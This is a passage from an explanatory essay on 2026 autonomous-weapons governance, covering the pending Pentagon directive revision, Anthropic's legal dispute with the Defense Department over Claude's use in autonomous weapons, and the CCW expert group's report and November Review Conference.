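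Meanwhile, the department plans to field far more autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone programmes, due to begin operating by October 2027. In a November 2025 speech, Hegseth defended accepting more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk in operations, since troops who wait years for a perfect drone may have to fight without one. The argument is persuasive for a cheap surveillance drone but weaker for a weapon that chooses its own targets, because a fault missed in testing then becomes an operational risk to nearby civilians and friendly troops.

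### The pending revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, orders the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest known set of rules.

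Annual reviews suit a technology that changes this quickly. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the updated directive should treat all the software used to find, rank and attack targets as a weapon system. The current directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover a language model that recommends targets to an officer. The officer formally selects the target, but automation bias could lead them to approve the model's recommendation with little scrutiny.

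In a letter to the department, US senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough to analyse the risks. The senator also asked how the new rules would prevent friendly fire, and warned that an enemy might trigger accidents in hastily fielded weapons so that allies would close their bases or airspace to American forces.

Congress may write parts of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, which would make the senior review a legal requirement. The draft borrows the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and its test of performance against adaptive adversaries. It goes further by requiring a way for operators to intervene, manual control if the automation fails, and a record of the data and logic behind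 each choice of target. It would also create a register of failures and near misses, and bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. It also urges the department to use autonomy as much as it can. The draft had not become law by early December.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

All these rules assume that the government decides when a weapon is reliable enough. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic challenged that assumption. The Arms Control Association reports that on January 9 Hegseth ordered the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove the safeguards in its contract against using its model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

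The company objected to the weapons on grounds of reliability. In a public statement that February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons and would endanger both troops and civilians. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence, and offered to work with the department on research to improve the technology.

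The department responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers the government considers a danger to its systems. Anthropic sued. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the company requested a rehearing on October 13. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

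The two rulings point in opposite directions, but they answered different legal questions, and neither decided whether Claude was fit to control a weapon.

The government's best argument is that a supplier should not be able to veto military operations. Voters can replace a president and Congress can question a general, but neither can dismiss the head of a company. If a supplier could switch off or alter a model during a battle, people might die because of a contract dispute. The department also knows the mission, the enemy and the rest of the weapon, which may contain monitors that catch a model's mistakes, so a model too unreliable to work alone might be acceptable as one component.

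The June memorandum addresses this last fear. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The ban on unapproved changes is also good engineering, because test results apply only to the version that was tested. But under the ban on disabling, a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault can warn the military but cannot stop the system without approval, so someone in the department must be ready to act on the warning at once.

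Anthropic's best argument is that the maker of a component knows its weaknesses and has a duty not to sell it for a purpose it cannot support. Engineers would expect a manufacturer to state a product's operating domain and would not see that as interfering in the customer's business. Claude is a foundation model, a type the National Academies found inadequate in 2025, and better average performance since then does not show how it behaves when an enemy tries to deceive it. The government may not be able to check this itself, since the Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* questions whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to evaluate models whose makers keep the details secret.

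A company may be too cautious for fear of bad publicity, or too confident when a large contract is at stake, and a competitor with lower standards can take the work. The company is best placed to describe how the model fails, and the department is best placed to test the finished weapon in the conditions it will face, but both have reasons to favor a particular result. An independent tester with access to both the model and the weapon could check their findings, which is the job of the office that Hegseth cut.

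## The international negotiations on autonomous weapons

A national directive binds only one country's forces, and that country can rewrite it. Governments have sought a common rule in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces these talks to 2013. The convention itself is mostly procedural, and separate protocols restrict particular weapons, such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Many of the governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons want it added as another protocol.

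### The consensus rule

The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any one of them formally objects. Governments do not object at random, but if each party independently had a 1 percent chance of objecting, a proposal would pass about 28 percent of the time (0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28).

The major military powers take part because nobody can outvote them, but they can also block whatever they dislike. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, says that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The parties did add a protocol in 2003, but it deals with munitions left unexploded after a war.

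The parties gave the detailed work to a Group of Governmental Experts, which any of them can join. The group's task for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This wording let opponents of a treaty take part, since the elements could later go into a treaty, a political declaration or nothing at all. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired 30 days of formal meetings and kept revising a draft known as the rolling text. The group adopted its final report on September 4, 2026.

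### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The group first had to agree on a definition of the weapons it was discussing. The November 2024 version, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2025), covered weapons able to "identify and/or select, and engage a target" without a human user's intervention in those tasks. By December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) had dropped "and/or", so the definition covered only weapons able to identify, select and engage a target without that intervention.

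In a statement on the last day, transcribed by the United Nations, In den Bosch explained that the final wording depends on what a system is capable of doing, regardless of the purpose its designers had in mind. The group had considered and rejected proposals to include that purpose. The United States, by contrast, told the UN in 2024 that its definition depends on the function for which people use the machine. Under the US directive, a Patriot battery is autonomous only in automatic mode. By the chair's reading, it would seem to count in either mode, because it has the capability to fire automatically whether or not the crew has selected that mode.

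The chair also explained that a weapon sent against a group of targets can fall outside the characterisation if the people planning the attack have picked out a particular formation, but falls inside it if they have only named a class of targets, such as tanks, and the weapon decides which objects belong to that class. This does not settle how the characterisation applies if the formation scatters before the drones arrive. The explanation is a statement for the record, and Colombia later asked that future work be based on it as well as on the text.

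### The draft provisions and the engineering behind them

In den Bosch presented the report a week later at a preparatory meeting for the CCW's Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial automatic transcript, contains his summary and the reactions of about 25 governments. Some of the new report's provisions build on the group's 2023 report, which had already asked states, where necessary, to limit a weapon's targets, duration, area and scale of operation, and to train its operators. In den Bosch said on September 3 that one paragraph was essentially the 2023 wording with clarifications, which suggests that at least some of those points were kept.

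| Provision | Engineering requirement behind it | Outcome in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People can understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances | Validation across the operating domain; explanation | Kept |
| The weapon is reliable and predictable, and its use is traceable | Measured failure rates; known behaviour in unfamiliar conditions; recording | Dropped |
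| Testing, including realistic simulation | Verification and validation | Technical details left for later |
| Measures against bias | Representative training data | Kept in general terms |
| Limits on targets, time, area and scale | A stated operating domain | Agreed in 2023 |
| Training and instructions for operators | An overseer who knows how the system fails | Agreed in 2023 |
| Control and human judgment | Human oversight | Kept, with few details |
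| A person authorises material changes to the mission or targets | Operation within the tested limits | Dropped |
| A new legal review after the weapon is modified | Fresh assurance for each new version | Dropped |

The last two omissions matter most for learned components. Suppose an officer sends a drone to attack tanks in a certain valley for 20 minutes. If the software extends the time or moves the drone on to the next valley, the officer's judgment that the attack was lawful no longer covers it, and engineers may not have tested the drone in those conditions. Retraining the software can also make an earlier review out of date before the mission starts. France and the United States said that the question of modified weapons needs more work, so negotiators may take it up again.

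Even the provisions that remain create no new duties by themselves. Türkiye put on record its view that "must" in the text only reflects obligations a state already has, and that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard. France, which was much more favourable to a treaty, also reminded colleagues before the adoption that the text was not one.

### The loss of "reliable" and "predictable"

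The wording on reliability was removed very late. On September 3, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Armenia welcomed the safeguards on reliability that were still in the revised draft. The group adopted the report the following night without them. Brazil, Cuba, Ireland and Norway complained at the preparatory meeting about the loss, and Austria said that a few delegations, which it did not name, had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

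Brazil said that every earlier version had included the references to reliability, predictability and traceability. This may be an overstatement, since *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that observers in January already found such wording missing from the draft.

In den Bosch had explained on September 3 that some delegations objected to terms in one paragraph because humanitarian law does not use them and states interpret them differently. He probably meant these words. The objection has some merit. Engineers define reliability as the probability that something works as required for a stated time under stated conditions, so "reliable" means little without a figure and an operating domain. But "understood", which stayed in the text, is just as vague, and states could have defined the other terms instead of deleting them.

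The provision on understanding cannot replace the missing words. A commander may understand that a drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier in one attack out of ten. The drone then meets the provision but is still a bad weapon. Existing law may forbid its use near buses, but the provision doesn't require anyone to improve it. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had argued in *Box IV* (2026) that people can understand a weapon's effects only if it is predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Understanding clearly requires predictability, but reliability is a separate quality, which is a good reason to list it separately.

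A less visible change also weakened the draft. An earlier version would have had states ensure that people understand the weapon. In den Bosch changed this to ensuring that its use and effects can be understood, because nobody can guarantee what another person understands. That is fair, but a ministry could now comply by writing a good manual, even if the crew has no time to read it.

### The technical work available to delegates

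Speakers who discussed the report at the preparatory meeting referred to one another's working papers, the 11 guiding principles the group had agreed on earlier, and a joint appeal by the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross. None cited a technical study or mentioned JASON, the Royal Society or the National Academies. The phrases about prediction and testing resemble those organizations' reviews because both deal with the same problems, but nothing in the September debate indicates that delegates took the phrases from the reviews.

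Technical work reached the delegates mainly through events around the meetings. The UN disarmament office's page for the 2026 sessions (UNODA, 2026) lists several by UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research. In March, UNIDIR introduced a field manual on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, with realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, and questions to guide a legal analysis. Between August 31 and September 3, it ran four early-morning workshops in which delegates worked through scenarios from its collection.

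Lawyers can use these scenarios roughly as engineers use scenario-based testing. A delegate who has to decide whether a drone may attack a truck near a market will soon ask how often the drone mistakes one truck for another. That question can't be answered from the scenarios, because they contain no measurements of how a real weapon performs.

In March, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and Canada's defence department presented a report on military purchasing. SIPRI pointed out that purchasing is when ministries conduct legal reviews, carry out assurance and specify how people will interact with a weapon. The report may be the most useful of the contributions for engineers, because a requirement left out of the contract is unlikely to shape the product. The page also lists working papers from Egypt, Türkiye, the Red Cross and a private association.

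### Meaningful human control

The treaty's supporters adopted "meaningful human control" as their slogan after a British campaign group introduced the phrase in 2013. It was meant to exclude cases where a person merely presses a button when a light comes on. The Patriot shootings showed that a crew can formally control a weapon but have little basis for deciding not to fire.

The phrase "meaningful human control" no longer appears in the group's text. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) describes delegates arguing over "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in September 2025. The 2026 report uses only "control and human judgment". A side event during the last session was titled "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

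The terms "control" and "judgment" reflect different ideas of what a person must do. "Control" suggests that someone can influence the weapon while it operates, but a person can finish exercising "judgment", the term in the US directive, before launch. Italy told the preparatory meeting that under the report people may exercise judgment and control directly or indirectly. Türkiye added that neither word requires constant direct control in every phase. Russia wants to leave the forms and methods of control to each state.

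The word "meaningful" would not have solved this by itself, since no engineer could test a weapon against it. A testable rule would have to specify the overseer's knowledge, time and authority for each kind of weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war and attends the talks as an observer, criticised the report for giving general principles without such operational guidance, although the ICRC's own statements still use the word "meaningful".

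### A ban on unpredictable weapons

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants to ban those that target people and restrict the rest. The ban on unpredictable weapons draws most directly on the technical findings. Humanitarian law requires attackers to keep to military targets and weigh the expected harm to civilians, and they can do neither if they cannot foresee what a weapon will strike. According to Brazil, the September report did not even restate that the law already prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

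This argument still holds if the technology improves, because the ban would cover fewer weapons as they become more predictable. But a lower error rate does not by itself make a weapon predictable. Suppose one drone attacks the wrong vehicle in 1 percent of cases, with no pattern its makers can find, and another does so in 2 percent of cases, but only at dusk. A commander can avoid nearly all of the second drone's mistakes by keeping it on the ground at dusk. A ban on unpredictable weapons would favour the second drone despite its higher error rate, and so would most safety engineers.

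The word "explain" is harder to apply. If a ministry must explain how the network reached each answer, the ban would cover practically every weapon that recognises targets with a camera and a neural network, however well it performed in tests. If the ministry only has to explain which kinds of object the weapon attacks, under what conditions and with how many errors, a thoroughly tested weapon might be allowed. "Sufficiently" allows both readings, and states would have to choose one before it was clear which weapons were banned.

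Checking compliance would be difficult under either reading. The CCW has no inspectors. Inspectors under other treaties can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may run different software, and an update can give one the other's software in minutes. Türkiye also insisted that nothing in the September report requires a state to share source code or training data. Even with a network's parameters, inspectors would have to test the weapon itself. After a suspicious attack, they would need a record of what the sensors received and what the software selected. Dropping traceability from the text therefore makes any future ban harder to enforce and accidents harder to investigate.

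### Strict testing instead of bans

Some who share these doubts about reliability still reject a ban. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, expects AI weapons to share the faults of self-driving cars. These include hallucinations (reporting things that are not there), poor handling of uncertainty, planning failures, and hidden faults that appear only in use. She considers generative AI and AI agents highly unsuitable for weapons, but concludes that AI weapons need rigorous governance and testing instead of outright bans, because AI has so many civilian uses.

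The technology's civilian uses are a reason not to ban it, but a much weaker reason not to ban weapons with certain effects. The CCW already prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently, and surgeons and surveyors still use lasers. Similarly, a rule against unpredictable weapons would not restrict the software in a delivery drone.

Testing and bans also overlap. A test needs a pass mark, and if weapons that fail may not enter service, the test amounts to a ban on those weapons. Cummings and the ICRC differ mainly on who sets the pass mark and whether a state that ignores it breaks international law.

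Autonomous weapons will need testing however much the technology improves, because a claim that a weapon has become reliable needs evidence, and a lower error rate takes more trials to demonstrate. Cummings's judgment on generative AI is more likely to become outdated because these models are improving quickly, although better average performance would not by itself remove the hidden faults she describes.

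She also warns that relying only on simulation could lead to catastrophic oversights, because many faults in self-driving cars appeared only on real roads. The expert group, however, had been moving toward simulation. According to the United Nations, In den Bosch explained in the final session that delegates had adjusted the testing provision to cover simulations and to avoid turning battlefields into testing grounds. He thought it still needed to define what makes a simulation realistic. Both concerns are reasonable, and Cummings's call for governments to build physical test ranges is one way to address them. A range can expose a sensor to real dust and glare without endangering civilians, although it cannot reproduce everything an enemy might try.

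Under this approach, the army that wants the weapon would normally also test it. Cummings proposes international work on standard evaluation methods, with transparency about how militaries use AI. States could publish a method without publishing their results. Allies might then trust one another's tests, but a rival would have little reason to, because it could not see whether the weapon had passed.

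### Existing law and national reviews

Governments that oppose a treaty make less use of the technical findings. Russia told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons with AI, and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions or prohibitions. It added that autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians in war. Jurist reports that at the Review Conference the United States preferred voluntary, non-binding norms. In its 2024 submission, the United States said the most important issue was whether people can rely on these weapons to select and engage targets. It pointed to ship defences such as Aegis and Phalanx, in use for decades without controversy.

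Russia's claim about reduced harm depends heavily on reliability. Refusing autonomous weapons could lead to more civilian deaths if they make fewer mistakes than soldiers, but the claim fails if they make more. The legal part of the argument does not depend on performance, because the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians applies to any weapon. Aegis and Phalanx only partly support the American case because they mostly defend ships against missiles and aircraft, with few civilians nearby, and so provide little evidence of how a drone would perform when looking for trucks in a town.

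Even if existing law applies to autonomous weapons, what it requires can be unclear. The United States itself said in September that the group needs more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new review. It can argue that clarifying the law does not require a treaty, but as long as states disagree about the answers, each will apply its own, which is the "myriad of national approaches" that Austria warned against.

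The argument is weakest on compliance, because each state would check only itself. The treaty duty to review new weapons does not bind the United States or Türkiye. The United States follows its own rules, and Türkiye told the group that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations. A new treaty would not automatically provide for inspectors either, but it could require every party to conduct reviews, repeat them after significant updates, and report that it had done so.

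### Objections that better testing would not remove

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object even to one that never made a mistake. They hold that a machine should not decide to kill a person on the basis of sensor readings, because it cannot recognise the value of the life it takes. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people rests largely on ethical concerns of this kind. A perfect test result would not address these concerns, because it would show only that the weapon kills its intended targets and no one else.

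Critics of the dignity argument reply that shells and mines also kill soldiers whom nobody has looked at, and that those soldiers are no better off. They add that civilians would hardly prefer a frightened soldier who would shoot them to an autonomous weapon that would spare them. These replies show that dignity is not the only consideration, but people who think some ways of killing are wrong in themselves need not accept a comparison of casualties. The disagreement is moral, and engineers cannot resolve it by measurement. Cuba, Ireland and Panama regretted that the September report left out ethical considerations altogether.

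Accountability is a partly separate concern. Suppose a drone destroys an ambulance after the commander followed the instructions, the developers passed every required test and the operator had no time to intervene. Each can blame the others. Fewer errors would make such cases rarer, and a good recording would help investigators find out what happened, but people would still have to decide who was responsible.

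The states did agree that nobody can transfer accountability for decisions involving autonomous weapons to a machine, according to the ICRC's account of the report. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed this principle in the draft and argued that real accountability also requires meaningful human control. The coalition has a point, because blaming a commander who could neither foresee nor stop an attack does not make another attack less likely. A state can still owe compensation for what its forces do, which may help the victims even when no individual deserves punishment.

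### The November 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva for a week in November to decide what to do with the report. The talks ran through the last night, ending just before 5 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, according to Bot Mutiny. Jurist reports that the conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. The conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, and the states will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

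A bloc of seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had led the push for a treaty and wanted to negotiate it within one year. The Guardian, as summarised by Bot Mutiny, attributes the failure to Russian objections. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swissinfo report that lists the United States among the opponents of a treaty mandate. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, describes both Russia and the United States as reluctant. Under the consensus rule, either country could have blocked the mandate alone, so these accounts differ more in emphasis than in substance.

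At the September meeting, China supported further rules for new technologies within the convention and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not say whether the result should be binding. India wanted enough time for further deliberation and warned against stigmatising the technology.

European governments were also divided. Besides the three in the bloc, Norway and Switzerland wanted negotiations aimed at binding rules, possibly combined with non-binding guidelines. France could support a negotiating mandate but would accept less. Germany called for a "meaningful instrument". Britain asked for a mandate with broad support and did not call for a treaty. Türkiye, a NATO member like most of the others, opposed using the group's work as a step towards binding rules.

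The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a treaty, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the compromise as diluted. The new mandate goes further than the old one because the group must now draft an instrument, not just elements of one, but it falls well short of what most governments at the conference wanted. Engineers still have no new guidance on what evidence a weapon must have, and they are unlikely to get any before the end of 2028.

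### How many states want a treaty

Support for negotiations grew quickly, but the published figures measure different things. Varella reports that 42 states backed a joint statement in September 2025. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, says that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text rose from over 40 to over 70 in one week in March 2026, after a group of African states joined. Stop Killer Robots (2026) specified in August that 66 of these were parties to the CCW, just over half of the convention's 128 parties.

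The figure of 98 comes from *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which the Stop Killer Robots coalition published midway through the November conference. Jurist describes the same 98 more loosely, as states that support or are open to negotiating such an instrument. The count is the coalition's reading of what governments said, and no vote took place.

A larger number of states, 163, voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. Any UN member can vote there, including states outside the CCW, and a majority is enough to pass a resolution. Such resolutions are not binding, so a government can vote for one and still oppose a treaty. Adding the two figures together, or counting all 163 states as supporters of a ban, would considerably exaggerate the support for one.

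### The meetings in 2027 and 2028

The expert group will have to decide how detailed the instrument should be. In September the United States asked for more sessions each year and for subgroups on particular legal and technical questions. It also wants states to exchange information voluntarily about how they apply the law to these weapons. Opponents of a treaty could use such arrangements to delay it, but the work is necessary anyway. Diplomats are unlikely to settle what counts as a realistic simulation, or which software updates require a new review, in a full meeting of 128 states. France named test methods, modified weapons and changes to mission limits as subjects for further expert work. Engineers could help most with writing the provisions on these subjects.

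The group still has to work by consensus, so the governments that blocked a treaty mandate in November can also keep binding rules out of the text. Supporters have other options. Panama has suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference to consider a new protocol. On the campaign's August figures, supporters would have just enough parties if every government that favoured negotiations also favoured that procedure. They could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties.

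Singapore argued in September that a treaty without the states most capable of building autonomous weapons would hardly be effective. South Africa, which wants negotiations, also warned against moving them elsewhere. A treaty without the most capable states would still bind its members' armies and the companies that sell to them. Its members could also agree on testing and recording rules without waiting for Russia or the United States.
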